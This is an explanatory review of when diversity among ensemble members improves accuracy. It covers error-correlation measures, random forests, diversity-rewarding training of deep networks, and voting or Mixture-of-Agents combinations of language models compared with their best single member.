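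Tang and colleagues also used the measures to build ensembles for eleven yes/no classification tasks. They trained 300 support vector machines (a standard type of classifier), started from the one with the lowest training error, and repeatedly added whichever most increased diversity by the chosen measure, up to 150 members. These ensembles beat single support vector machines on only two tasks, and narrowly. On heart disease records, a single machine had an error of 16.4%, the ensemble that minimised double fault 16.5%, and the ensemble that maximised disagreement 26.2%. Double fault did better than disagreement on ten of the eleven tasks, probably because it penalises errors, which keeps inaccurate members out.

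*A Diversity-aware Model for Majority Vote Ensemble Accuracy* (Lim and Durrant, 2020) reports a more favourable result. Its formula combines the members' average accuracy with their average error correlation, rather than using a diversity measure alone. For positively correlated errors, the formula uses the same beta curve that Zhang applied to language models. On six real data sets, including handwritten digits and film reviews, its predictions for votes of up to 100 members were never more than five percentage points off and usually within two. All members of an ensemble came from one training procedure and had similar accuracy, as in Kuncheva and Whitaker's first simulation. The formula assumes equal accuracy, so the result does not carry over to a mixture of strong and weak members.

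### Why weak models look diverse

Language models from different developers often differ widely in accuracy, which can distort a diversity measure badly. One measure that Kim examined, which he calls strict diversity, is the share of cases on which two members are not both right. It equals disagreement plus double fault. Since a pair's average error is double fault plus half of disagreement, disagreement is twice the difference between average error and double fault. Substituting gives

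strict diversity = 2 × average error − double fault.

Double fault lies between zero and the average error, so strict diversity lies between one and two times the average error. Two identical copies of a model that is wrong 40% of the time therefore score 0.4 on strict diversity, twice as high as two models that are each wrong 10% of the time and never on the same question. In Kim's three pools of language models, the rank correlations between strict diversity and average error were 0.991, 0.988 and 0.967.

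Error correlation can also make weak partners look useful. Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, points out that two members of different accuracy can't reach a correlation of 1. Let p be the stronger member's accuracy and q the weaker one's. Even if the weaker member is right only where the stronger one is also right, and so can never correct it, their correlation is only

√(q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q))).

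Suppose one member has accuracy 0.9 and another has accuracy 0.6, and the weaker one is right only on cases the stronger one also gets right. The weaker member never corrects the stronger one, yet the correlation between their correctness is only 0.41. Two members with accuracy 0.9 and a correlation of 0.6 each correct the other on 3.6% of all cases, so the pair with the higher correlation is the one whose members can help each other.

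Ali divides the correlation by this maximum and tests whether the adjusted figure predicts gains better. He pooled the answers of ten openly available language models in all 45 pairs, giving the stronger model 60% of the vote and the weaker one 40%. The table shows how much of the variation in gain over the stronger model each quantity explained, where 1 is all of it:

| Predictor | Graduate-level questions (SuperGPQA) | Graduate science (GPQA) | Digital forensics tasks |
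|---|---|---|---|
| Error correlation | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Adjusted error correlation | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Accuracy gap between the two models | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| Ali's formula | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.73 |

The adjustment helps a lot on the first test and little on the others. Ali's formula combines the quantities, starting from rescues (questions that only the weaker model gets right) and harms (questions that only the stronger model gets right). On SuperGPQA, voting achieved about 34% of the possible rescues and incurred about 17% of the possible harms. Possible harms always exceed possible rescues by exactly the accuracy gap. At these rates, the formula predicts a gain only if the share of questions the weaker model can rescue is at least about as large as that gap.

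The formula needs graded answers, which can often be used to test the vote directly. With two answers per model to each question, testing the vote ranked the SuperGPQA pairs with a correlation of 0.90 to the final result, compared with 0.73 for the formula. The formula is more useful when there is only one answer per model to each question, because a 40:60 vote then always follows the stronger model.

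### How often three language models beat the best of them

Kim audited every possible group of three models from each pool, counting a vote as correct when at least two members were right. MMLU-Pro is the hard multiple-choice test that Chen also used, TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions, and MuSiQue requires models to combine facts from several paragraphs and write a short answer.

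| | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 30 | 22 | 20 |
| Questions | 453 | 400 | 578 |
| Groups of three | 4,060 | 1,540 | 1,140 |
| Groups whose vote beat their best member | 9.95% | 4.68% | 0.61% |
| Same, with the best member chosen on other questions | 16.2% | 12.8% | 3.4% |
| Average gain over the best member, in percentage points | −3.7 | −2.7 | −7.1 |

In every group, some member was right on at least one question that the best member got wrong. In most groups, the vote still did not beat the best member, however Kim chose that member. He also tried groups of four, counting ties as wrong, and none of them beat its best member.

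An exact identity shows what a group of three needs. Let B be the best member's accuracy, D the average double fault of the three pairs, and F the share of questions that all three get wrong. A question with exactly two wrong members adds one pair to the double faults, and a question with three wrong members adds three pairs. The three double faults therefore add up to

3D = (share with exactly two wrong) + 3F.

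The vote fails when two or three members are wrong, so its error is 3D − 3F + F, or 3D − 2F. Subtracting the best member's accuracy from the vote's accuracy gives

gain = 1 − B − 3D + 2F.

Take 100 questions and members X, Y and Z, who get 85, 80 and 75 right. X and Y are both wrong on 8 questions, X and Z on 9, and Y and Z on 11, and all three are wrong on 5. Then 3D = 0.28 and

gain = 1 − 0.85 − 0.28 + 0.10 = −0.03.

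The vote scores 82, three points below X. Y or Z correctly answers 10 of the 15 questions X gets wrong, but on 7 of these the other is also wrong, so the right answer loses two to one. The vote therefore corrects X on only 3 questions, and it overrules X on 6 that X had right. In Kim's pools, correct answers were wrongly overruled on average between 2.7 and 3.9 times as often as wrong answers were corrected.

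If all three members were wrong on 8 questions instead of 5, with the same accuracies and double faults, the gain would be +0.03. The vote improves because the same double faults fall on fewer questions, even though the co-failure ceiling drops from 95% to 92%. Every pairwise measure is the same in both cases.

### What is left when accuracy is held fixed

Kim compared five measures with the gain over the best member: strict diversity, disagreement, double fault, error overlap and focal diversity. Error overlap is the share of questions that both members get wrong, out of those that at least one of the two gets wrong. Focal diversity is high when a member's failures seldom coincide with failures of the rest. Kim calculated rank correlations first unadjusted and then controlling for the best member's accuracy and the average accuracy.

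| Measure | MMLU-Pro, unadjusted | TruthfulQA, unadjusted | MuSiQue, unadjusted | MMLU-Pro, adjusted | TruthfulQA, adjusted | MuSiQue, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict diversity | −0.68 | −0.57 | −0.43 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Disagreement | −0.69 | −0.62 | −0.59 | 0.29 | 0.25 | −0.13 |
| Double fault | −0.48 | −0.30 | −0.18 | −0.40 | −0.52 | −0.18 |
| Error overlap | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.52 | −0.21 | −0.18 | 0.16 |
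| Focal diversity | −0.49 | −0.50 | −0.60 | 0.11 | 0.09 | −0.34 |

Without adjustment for members' accuracy, diversity appears to harm a vote and shared errors appear to help it. Much of this pattern reflects differences in accuracy, because groups with weak members score high on diversity and their votes tend to be less accurate than their best member. On the two multiple-choice tests, the adjustment reverses the sign of every measure's relation with gain except that of double fault, which stays negative as theory predicts. The results on MuSiQue are mixed.

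Double fault still has the clearest relation to gain, but the relation is weaker than it looks in the table. The gain identity contains the term −3D, so a negative relation is partly arithmetic. At a fixed average accuracy, double fault, disagreement and strict diversity also carry the same information, because any one of them determines the other two. When Kim adjusted for the accuracy of each of the three members separately, the correlations for double fault shrank to −0.28, −0.20 and −0.07, and the last could easily be zero.

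He also tried to predict gains on new questions. The three members' accuracies alone explained about 60% of the variation in gain on MMLU-Pro, 51% on TruthfulQA and 65% on MuSiQue. Adding any of the five diversity measures raised these figures by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

These figures have several limits. Kim used only questions to which every model gave a readable answer, and these were easier than the ones he left out. When he used all the questions that a given group had answered, the share of winning groups on MMLU-Pro fell from 9.95% to 7.78%. The groups also share members, so the 4,060 groups amount to far fewer independent tests. On MuSiQue, Kim counted correct members instead of matching written answers, and voting on the wording of answers beat the best member in only 3 of 1,140 groups. The correlations describe existing models and do not show whether making a model's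 errors more different would change the gain.

### Choosing diverse models of similar accuracy

Diversity may still help to choose among candidates once accuracy is taken into account. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) searched for teams of language models by scoring them on their members' quality and on how much their errors and predictions differed. Teams chosen this way consistently did better than teams chosen on quality alone.

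Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured diversity without graded answers. They collected repeated replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and tested how well a file-compression program could shrink two models' replies together, since replies with shared patterns compress better as a pair. They then removed the part of the result that reply length and mix of characters could explain. Across ten unrelated tests, pairs with more different replies tended to give the same wrong answer less often, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning.

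They also ranked all 501,942 possible groups of five models by this measure and compared the top 200 with other groups of equal average accuracy. A group gave an answer only if at least three of its five models agreed on it. The diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong and 72.4 right answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 and 71.6 for the others. The effect is small, and because average accuracy was held equal, it gives no reason to swap a strong model for a weaker, more unusual one.

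## When does it pay to give up member accuracy for diversity?

Someone who trains the members of an ensemble, rather than choosing among finished models, can deliberately make each one slightly less accurate so that their errors overlap less. Decision trees are the classic case in which this makes the ensemble more accurate.

### Bagging and random forests

A decision tree sorts cases with a series of questions, each about one feature, such as whether a patient's blood pressure is above 140. The training algorithm picks the question that best separates the classes, splits the cases by the answer and repeats this within each group. The final groups are called leaves, and each predicts the most common label among its training cases. A tree can grow until it fits its training data perfectly, but changing a few of those cases may alter an early question and every question below it.

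Breiman (1996), in *Bagging Predictors*, used this instability by bagging 50 classification trees and combining their votes. On eleven data sets, the vote made between 6% and 77% fewer errors than a single tree trained on all the data. Beating that tree is harder than beating the average member, because each bagged tree learns from only part of the data. The improvement was smallest on the diabetes records, where bagging lowered the error from 25.3% to 23.9%, close to the 22.3% reached by the best of 22 other methods.

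Bagging helps only if the model changes when its training data change. Breiman found that bagging can make stable methods slightly less accurate, because averaging helps them little and each copy learns from a poorer sample.

Random forests also limit the features available at each split. Breiman grew full-size trees on sonar recordings with 60 features and varied how many features each split could choose from. Beyond about four, the trees' average margin stopped improving while the correlation between the trees kept rising. The forest's error was lowest at about four to eight features, then rose slowly. On a larger set of satellite images, adding features kept improving the trees, and the forest's error fell slightly.

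He also built an artificial data set with ten classes and 1,000 yes/no features that each carried little information. The trees were poor, but guessing would have been wrong 90% of the time:

| Features allowed at each branching point | Average tree's error | Correlation | Forest's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.012 | 10.7% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.045 | 3.0% |
| 25 | 60% | 0.065 | 2.8% |

The lowest possible error was 1.0%. With 2,000 or more trees, the forest's vote was accurate even though the individual trees were usually wrong, because their errors were almost uncorrelated and could be spread across nine wrong classes. Even here, more accurate trees made better forests, although they were five times as correlated.

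### Why deep trees suit this trade and shallow trees do not

The reason is easiest to see when trees predict numbers. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) explains that randomising a training method raises the variance of a single model and usually its bias, though the bias often rises less. *When do Random Forests work?* (2025) shows that a forest has the same bias as its individual trees, while its variance is roughly one tree's variance times the correlation between trees. Leaving out noise, a large forest's squared error is therefore about

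squared bias + correlation × variance of one tree.

The following figures are invented to show how this works:

| Trees | Squared bias | Variance of one tree | Correlation | One tree's error | Forest's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep, all features allowed | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 11 | 6 |
| Deep, few features allowed | 1.5 | 12 | 0.3 | 13.5 | 5.1 |
| Very shallow | 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 9 | 8.5 |

Restricting the features makes each deep tree worse but improves the forest, because most of a deep tree's error is variance. The shallow tree is the best of the three on its own but makes the worst forest. A tree with one or two splits cannot represent a complicated pattern, so all the shallow trees miss it in much the same way and averaging does not remove that error.

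Theisen and colleagues found the same contrast when trees vote. Voting removed little of the average tree's error in forests of very small trees. It removed a larger share as the trees gained leaves, up to the point where they fitted their training data.

Later work shows that restricting the features available at each split is not always a sacrifice. In the simulations of *When do Random Forests work?*, the restriction always lowered the forest's variance, and it also lowered the variance of single trees when the data were noisy. Liu and Mazumder (2024), in *Randomization Can Reduce Both Bias and Variance*, found that random forests can have less bias than bagging when the data contain patterns that bagging misses. This is compatible with the formula, because a forest has the same bias as its own trees, and those differ from bagged trees.

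### Rewarding diversity in neural networks

The members of a deep ensemble usually differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they see the training data. Researchers have tried many ways to make them differ more. One is bagging, but *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) notes that it often harms deep networks.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested the trade directly on 574 ensembles that classified images. Each ensemble had four networks of the same design, or three on ImageNet, the largest of the four data sets. It averaged the networks' predicted probabilities instead of counting votes. The networks trained together to minimise

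average member's loss − β × diversity,

where loss measures how far predictions are from the right answers. A positive β rewards diversity, a negative β penalises it, and β = 0 is ordinary training. Abe and colleagues tried four measures of diversity. One is the gap between the average member's loss and the ensemble's loss. Another is the variance in the probability that members give to the right answer. The other two use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far probability distributions lie apart, either between each member and the rest or among all members at once.

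They counted an ensemble as better or worse only if its test accuracy fell outside the normal range for ordinary training. These are the results of rewarding diversity:

| Diversity measure | Small networks: better | No clear change | Worse | Large networks: better | No clear change | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss gap | 17 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 23 |
| Variance | 20 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
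| Divergence from the rest | 10 | 2 | 11 | 1 | 12 | 18 |
| Divergence among all | 16 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Total | 63 | 11 | 12 | 16 | 35 | 83 |

Rewarding diversity helped 73% of the small-network ensembles and harmed about 61% of the large-network ones. The paper's own summary table differs from the totals behind these percentages by a few ensembles. The counts pool different reward strengths and designs, so they show the general direction of the effect but not the odds for a well-tuned ensemble. Rewarding one of the four diversity measures harmed small-network ensembles about as often as it helped them.

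On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks (a common image-recognition design) reached 71.5% accuracy with ordinary training, 71.1% with β = 0.5 and 70.2% with β = 0.9. Penalising diversity had the opposite pattern across the experiments, harming 56% of the small-network ensembles, while about three quarters of the large-network ones did as well as before or better.

### Confident, correct predictions leave no room for useful diversity

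Abe and colleagues attribute the difference to how the diversity reward affects answers that are already right. Suppose two members each give the right answer a probability of 0.99. Neither can go much higher, so they can differ much only if one becomes less sure. If one drops to 0.6, the ensemble's probability falls to about 0.8 and its loss rises from 0.01 to 0.23. If both members instead start at 0.5, one can move to 0.7 and the other to 0.3 without changing the ensemble's probability.

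Large networks make many confident, correct predictions. In an ensemble of ResNet-50 networks, about 55% of the predictions on ImageNet had a confidence above 0.9, and about 95% of those were correct. Small networks make more uncertain or wrong predictions, which disagreement between members can improve.

Rewarding diversity would be harmless if it affected only the members' errors, but no one can know during training which test cases the members will get wrong. Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble correctly classified most of the test images on which members trained for diversity differed most. This was true for both small and large networks, and they found a similar trend in random forests.

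Abe and colleagues tested the explanation in two further experiments. They trained large networks with squared error to predict unbounded numbers. One member can then overshoot while another undershoots, so confident answers should no longer be a problem. Rewarding diversity improved 12 of the 16 ensembles. They also trained classifiers with label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence. This reduced the harm from rewarding diversity but did not remove it, so confidence is probably only part of the explanation.

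### Members can fake diversity

With the loss gap as the diversity measure, β = 1 cancels the average member's loss and leaves only the ensemble's loss. Training then optimises exactly what one wants from the ensemble, so this joint training might seem the best choice. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, compared it with independent training for eight network designs on ImageNet. Independent training won every time, by between 4 and 14 percentage points:

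| Members | Trained independently | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ResNet-18 | 68.1% | 62.7% |
| 3 ResNet-34 | 73.1% | 68.9% |
| 5 MobileNet V3-small | 67.4% | 57.3% |
| 5 SqueezeNet V1.1 | 56.3% | 42.7% |

Although MobileNet and SqueezeNet are compact, the benefit Abe and colleagues found for small networks does not extend to full joint training here.

Jeffares and colleagues explain that members can look diverse without being so. Suppose two members both correctly predict 10. If one adds 5 to all its predictions and the other subtracts 5, they predict 15 and 5. Their mean is still 10, but their variance has risen from 0 to 25 although neither has learned anything new. Joint training doesn't discourage this, because the ensemble's loss is unchanged, and a β above 1 rewards it. With β = 1.1, the training loss in this example falls from 0 to 25 − 1.1 × 25 = −2.5, and larger shifts would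 lower it without limit.

Jeffares and colleagues looked for signs of this in networks that predicted numbers on four data sets:

- As β approached 1, diversity jumped, often to well above the ensemble's own squared error.
- Removing each member's constant shift, which leaves the ensemble's predictions unchanged, typically removed about half of the diversity at β = 1.
- Dropping a few random members at test time did far more damage near β = 1, because the remaining members no longer cancelled one another's shifts.

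Constant shifts cancel on new cases too, so they cannot explain why joint training is less accurate. Shifts that vary from case to case are riskier, because members can learn to cancel one another on the training cases without doing so on new ones. In image classification, joint training did produce a larger gap between training and test loss. Jeffares and colleagues did not measure case-by-case shifts directly, so the link between these shifts and lower accuracy is plausible but indirect. The problem usually appeared only near β = 1, and they think a milder form of joint training may still be worth pursuing.

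The more recent *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) tests ensembles of diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. It describes attempts to make the members differ more, for example by withholding two classes of images from each one, and concludes that more diversity alone is not enough to improve the ensemble.

### Varied members or stronger ones?

Some diversity comes without a deliberate loss of accuracy, for example from combining networks of different designs. Abe and colleagues formed 1,050 mixed ensembles on CIFAR-10 and 427 on ImageNet, each with four networks of similar quality. They compared these with 25 uniform ensembles, whose networks all shared one design.

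At the same average member loss, mixed ensembles generally did slightly better than uniform ones, but the choice of members mattered much more. Older, weaker designs such as AlexNet disagreed a lot, while strong ones such as ResNet-152 gave nearly the same predictions, yet the best ensembles consisted of the strongest networks. Only three of the uniform ensembles were on ImageNet, so there is little evidence for comparing them with mixed ones there, but the advantage of stronger members is clear among the mixed ensembles alone.

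Within a single model family, the best strategy depended on the models' capacity. Abe and colleagues built random forests of different depths to recognise handwritten digits, and the best forest had the most diverse trees. Ensembles of ResNets kept improving as the networks grew wider and deeper. Their members became more diverse up to a certain size and more alike after that, when all further improvement came from better members.

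### A large gain is not the same as a good ensemble

Theisen and colleagues studied this turning point by bagging 30 random-feature classifiers, which pass the input through many fixed random transformations and learn only how to weight the results. Adding transformations raises the model's capacity. On handwritten digits, thyroid records and data on the toxicity of chemicals, the ensemble improvement rate rose with capacity, peaked where the classifiers first fit their training data without error, and then fell.

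Other models followed this pattern with some variation:

- Five ResNet-18 networks gained clearly less from voting when they fitted the training data perfectly. All the ensembles whose members disagreed less often than they erred were of this kind.
- The 25 copies of BERT disagreed less often than they erred on all seven language tasks and gained little.
- Random forests reached their highest improvement rate at the same point but stayed there, because a tree stops growing once every leaf contains only one class.

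The copies of BERT had separate pre-training, the long first stage of training on general text. People often start all members from the same pre-trained model instead, but according to *Asymmetric Duos* (2025), such members tend to be too similar for an ensemble to help much.

The improvement rate measures how much an ensemble improves on its average member, not its final accuracy, so a high rate alone is not a reason to build ensembles from less capable models. If small networks err on 30% of cases and voting removes half of their errors, the ensemble errs on 15%. If large networks err on 6% and voting removes only a fifth of their errors, the ensemble errs on 4.8%.

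Abe and colleagues' own experiment with random-feature classifiers illustrates this. The individual classifiers were least accurate and most diverse around the size at which they just fitted the training data. Yet the ensemble kept improving as the classifiers grew, even past that size. Member accuracy also mattered more than diversity in the ensembles that Jeffares and colleagues trained independently on ImageNet. Ten half-width ShuffleNets, another compact design, reached 61.0%, while five full-width ones reached 68.6%.

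Weaker members do not always gain more from being combined. Weakness helps only if it comes from errors that vary between members. Very shallow trees are weak compared with the best available model, but they gain little because they share the same bias. In Breiman's ten-class example, voting removed about 95% of the average tree's error when the trees had an error rate of 60%, but only 87% when they had an error rate of 80%.

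The same distinction applies to methods that improve single networks. *Sharpness-diversity tradeoff* (2024) studied training that makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its weights. This training improved individual ResNet-18 networks but made them more alike, so the ensemble improvement rate fell. A lower rate does not necessarily mean a worse ensemble, because the rate is measured relative to the networks' average error, which also fell.

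### One large model or several small ones?

Larger members usually need more resources, so a fair comparison has to hold the total fixed. Ruben (2024), in *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles*, proves that for random-feature models that predict numbers, splitting a fixed number of parameters (adjustable weights) among more models increases the error when each ensemble is tuned as well as possible. One large model is therefore best, but splitting increases the error only slightly as long as each member has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data.

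Networks that learn their own features may behave differently. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) studies language models trained in a setting where computing power is not the constraint. Once the total size was large enough, two models with 300 million parameters each did better than one with 600 million. An ensemble of three beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The paper points to earlier theory by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which the data contain several useful features, a single network tends to learn only one, and separately trained networks learn different ones. Random-feature models can't gain in this way because their features are fixed, which may explain why Ruben's result doesn't apply to these networks.

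*The Law of Multi-Model Collaboration* (2025) reports an even larger advantage for combinations drawn from 71 language models. As total size grows, its fitted curves level off at a loss of 1.25 for combinations and 2.21 for single models. But it scores combinations by the oracle, so 1.25 is only the best loss that averaging or voting could reach.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) compares averaged ensembles with single models at the same total size or training compute. Its fitted formulas predict that, for any two ensemble sizes, the ensemble with more members has a lower loss beyond some scale, given the same total size or compute. This holds only if the formulas remain valid at that scale, and it applies to equally good members of the same kind, not to weak models added to a strong one.

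## Can several weaker language models beat the best one?

Someone who pools finished language models can't retrain them to differ, but can either combine different models, most of them less accurate than the best one available, or ask the best one several times. Studies of this choice often reach different conclusions because they use different baselines. An ensemble can easily beat its average member, but beating its best member is harder, and beating several pooled answers from that best member, which take about as much compute as the mixture, is usually harder still. A few studies instead compare the ensemble with a larger model outside it.

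### Merging answers instead of counting votes

Mixture-of-Agents uses a language model instead of a vote to produce the final answer. Several models, called proposers, first answer the question separately. Another model, the aggregator, then receives the question and all the answers, with an instruction to judge them critically and write one better reply. The design can have more layers, in which several models each write a merged answer and the aggregator then merges those.

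*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* tested the method mainly on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 realistic instructions. A GPT-4-based judge compares each reply with one GPT-4 wrote, and the score is the percentage of comparisons won, adjusted for the judge's preference for long replies. Six openly available models combined in three layers scored 65.1. None of the six scored above 54 alone, and GPT-4o, then the top single model on the leaderboard, scored 57.5.

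The paper attributes part of this to diversity. A two-layer version scored 61.3 with six answers from six models and 56.7 with six answers from one model. Using different models also gave higher scores with two answers (58.8 against 54.5) and with three (58.0 against 56.1). But the result depends on which model supplies the repeated answers. The next table shows the scores with each model as the only proposer and Qwen1.5-110B as aggregator, and with each model as the aggregator for all six. The scores for each model on its own come from *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, which used the same models.

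| Model | Alone | As the only proposer | As aggregator for all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 53.1 | 63.8 | 52.9 |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 43.9 | 56.7 | 61.3 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 36.6 | 53.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | 34.4 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 30.2 | 54.8 | 48.4 |
| dbrx | 25.4 | 55.1 | 41.5 |

The figure of 56.7 matches Qwen1.5-110B, so the diversity comparison apparently used that model, which was only the second-best of the six. With WizardLM as the only proposer, the score was 63.8, higher than the mixture's 61.3.

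The aggregator mattered even more than the proposers. The same six proposals led to scores from 41.5 to 61.3, depending on which model merged them. WizardLM, the best single model, was a mediocre aggregator, and Llama-3-70B was a much better proposer than its own score suggests.

The aggregator scored much higher when it wrote a new answer than when it only picked one of the six. A merged answer may combine correct parts of several flawed ones, which is how merging, unlike voting, can get past the co-failure ceiling.

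### Six answers from the best model

*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* compares a mixture of six models with six proposals from WizardLM alone, using the same aggregator. The WizardLM proposals led to a score of 65.7 on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 59.1 for the mixture. On their own, the models in the mixture averaged 37.3, while WizardLM scored 53.1. The original Mixture-of-Agents paper reports 61.3 for what appears to be the same mixture, which would reduce the lead from 6.6 points to 4.4. A larger three-layer mixture scored 65.4, about the same as the repeated WizardLM proposals, but needed 13 model calls instead of 7.

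Merging repeated answers also improved stronger models. The scores of two small versions of Google's Gemma that led the same list rose from 76.7 to 78.5 and from 72.4 to 75.0 when each merged four of its own answers.

AlpacaEval measures a judge's preferences, so the paper also used three tests with right answers: MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge; CRUX, which involves predicting the inputs or outputs of short programs; and MATH, a set of competition problems. It combined three models of about the same size but different specialities: Qwen2-7B for general knowledge, DeepSeek-Coder for programming and Qwen2-Math for mathematics. Each of thirteen mixtures took six proposals from these models in different proportions, and Qwen2-7B merged them.

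| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, one answer | 66.2 | 49.5 | 69.6 |
| Best of the 13 mixtures | 68.9 | 47.0 | 67.6 |
| Six answers from the best model, merged by Qwen2-7B | 69.0 | 50.8 | 68.4 |
| Answers from the best model, merged by that model | 69.0 | 52.6 | 69.8 |

Even the best mixture for each test, picked in hindsight, did not beat repeated answers from the best model. On MMLU the difference was negligible, and 11 of the 13 mixtures beat a single answer from the best model. On CRUX and MATH, all 13 did worse than a single answer from the best model.

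Part of the loss comes from the aggregator. Qwen2-7B is weak at mathematics. When it merged six answers from the mathematics model, the result was less accurate than a single answer from that model. The mathematics model did slightly better when it merged its own answers, although it had room for only three short ones.

These comparisons assume that the user knows which model is best for the task. To drop that assumption, the paper averaged scores across the three tests, as if questions of all kinds arrived unlabelled. DeepSeek-Coder had the best average, and merging six of its answers gave 59.7%. Two mixtures of DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2-Math did better, by 0.17 and 0.35 percentage points. Weighting the tests so that each contributes equally to the differences raises these leads to about 0.6 and 0.7 points, but the other eleven mixtures still score below the merged DeepSeek-Coder answers.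 All thirteen mixtures beat a single answer from DeepSeek-Coder, which averaged 54.7%, so the result depends on which baseline is used.

### Quality against diversity in 200 mixtures

The researchers used the same three models to study what makes a mixture work. They varied the proportions of the models and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. This gave about 70 mixtures on each test, or more than 200 experiments in total. They measured quality as the average accuracy of the six proposers, and diversity with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct answers a set effectively contains.

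Both helped. The table shows how many points of accuracy went with a rise of one standard deviation (the typical spread among the mixtures) in one quantity while the other stayed fixed:

| | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the proposers | 2.6 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Diversity of their answers | 1.8 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

Quality and diversity together explained 69% to 77% of the variation in accuracy. The best results usually came from mixtures with high quality and fairly low diversity, since the most diverse mixtures had to include worse answers. On MMLU and CRUX, the fit improved when the measure of quality gave extra weight to the strongest proposers. An aggregator that can recognise good answers would produce this pattern, because it could ignore the bad ones. On MATH, where the aggregator was much weaker than the best proposer, the extra weight didn't help.

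*When Agents Disagree* (2026) attributes the clash between the two Mixture-of-Agents papers to exactly this ability to select, which neither of them varied systematically.

### Plain votes among unequal models

A vote selects a strong model's correct answer only if other models agree with it, so weak members should hurt voting more than they hurt a capable aggregator. Chen tested voting on all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models, which ranged from Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro down to small, cheap models. On average, the vote was 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, and 2 points less accurate on an easier mix of tests.

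Kim's audit of three-model votes, which used different models, also found an average loss. In Chen's groups, lower error correlation was associated with slightly better results, but the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

When 15 models voted on questions about Colombian law, the vote was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for Gemini alone, and would have ranked fifth among the individual models. Manrique and colleagues blame shared errors. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, although each question had three wrong options. The ranking of the models also changed little from one area of law to another, so the weaker ones had few areas of strength to contribute. Gemini was significantly more accurate than every other model, but its vote counted no more than that of Command R, the lowest scorer.

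In other recent studies, voting came closer to the accuracy of the best member. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models answered medical multiple-choice questions. *BioEVAL* (2026), which covers bioengineering, searched for the most accurate voting group on 359 questions. *SLMJury* (2026) had small language models judge whether other models' answers were correct, and formed every possible jury of three from the five best judges.

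| Vote | Accuracy of the vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 models, medicine | 88.0% | 88.3% |
| Best group of four, medicine | 89.4% | 88.3% |
| Best group of five, bioengineering | 92.5% | 90.0% |
| Best jury of three, judging answers | 89.61% | 89.55% |

The last three rows show the best of many groups, chosen on the same questions used to measure their accuracy, so they overstate accuracy on new questions. The best of the 495 possible four-model groups from the twelve models gained 1.1 points. The winning group in bioengineering included a Qwen model with only 0.8 billion parameters. Its errors may have complemented those of the larger models, but when many groups are compared, some win partly by luck. *BioEVAL* describes its gain of about nine questions as an upper bound.

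Voting also costs more. Asking all twelve medical models cost 10.2 times as much as asking the best one, and asking the best group of four cost 3.1 times as much.

Results can differ between tasks that look alike. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that, across five types of task, a vote beat its strongest member by about one point on two and did worse on three. Cascades, in which a cheap model answers first and passes uncertain cases to another, did better. On three types, cascades of cheaper models scored 0.6 to 2.6 points higher than OpenAI's GPT-6-sol at 1.2% to 3.3% of its estimated cost, though the smallest lead was not statistically significant. On the other two, the best cascades scored 3.9 and 7.1 points lower than GPT-6-sol. No single cascade setting worked for all five types.

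The same instability appears with models that read images as well as text. *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026) compared ensembles with their best member for each combination of data set, prompt and random seed. Many ways of combining models produced a gain, but a method that helped one group of models could harm another.

### When the members are about equally good

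If weak members are the problem, different models should have an advantage over repeated answers from the best model once their accuracy is similar. Chen tested this by comparing six models, fairly loosely matched with scores between 74% and 86.5%, with an equal number of separate answers from the best one. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 between the repeated answers and 0.42 between different models.

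With three answers per question, the different models were on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate. Chen repeated the comparison with 60 random divisions of the answers, and the different models were more accurate every time, by 1 to 5 points. On competition mathematics, where the models' errors were more alike, the lead was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

The results of the Mixture-of-Agents experiments are less clear. Llama-3.1-8B (66.4%) and Qwen2-7B (66.2%) are almost equally accurate on MMLU. Merging three answers from each gave 70.7%, which is better than merging six answers from Qwen (69.0%) but worse than merging six from Llama (71.3%). In this case, diversity between models gave no improvement over repeated answers from Llama.

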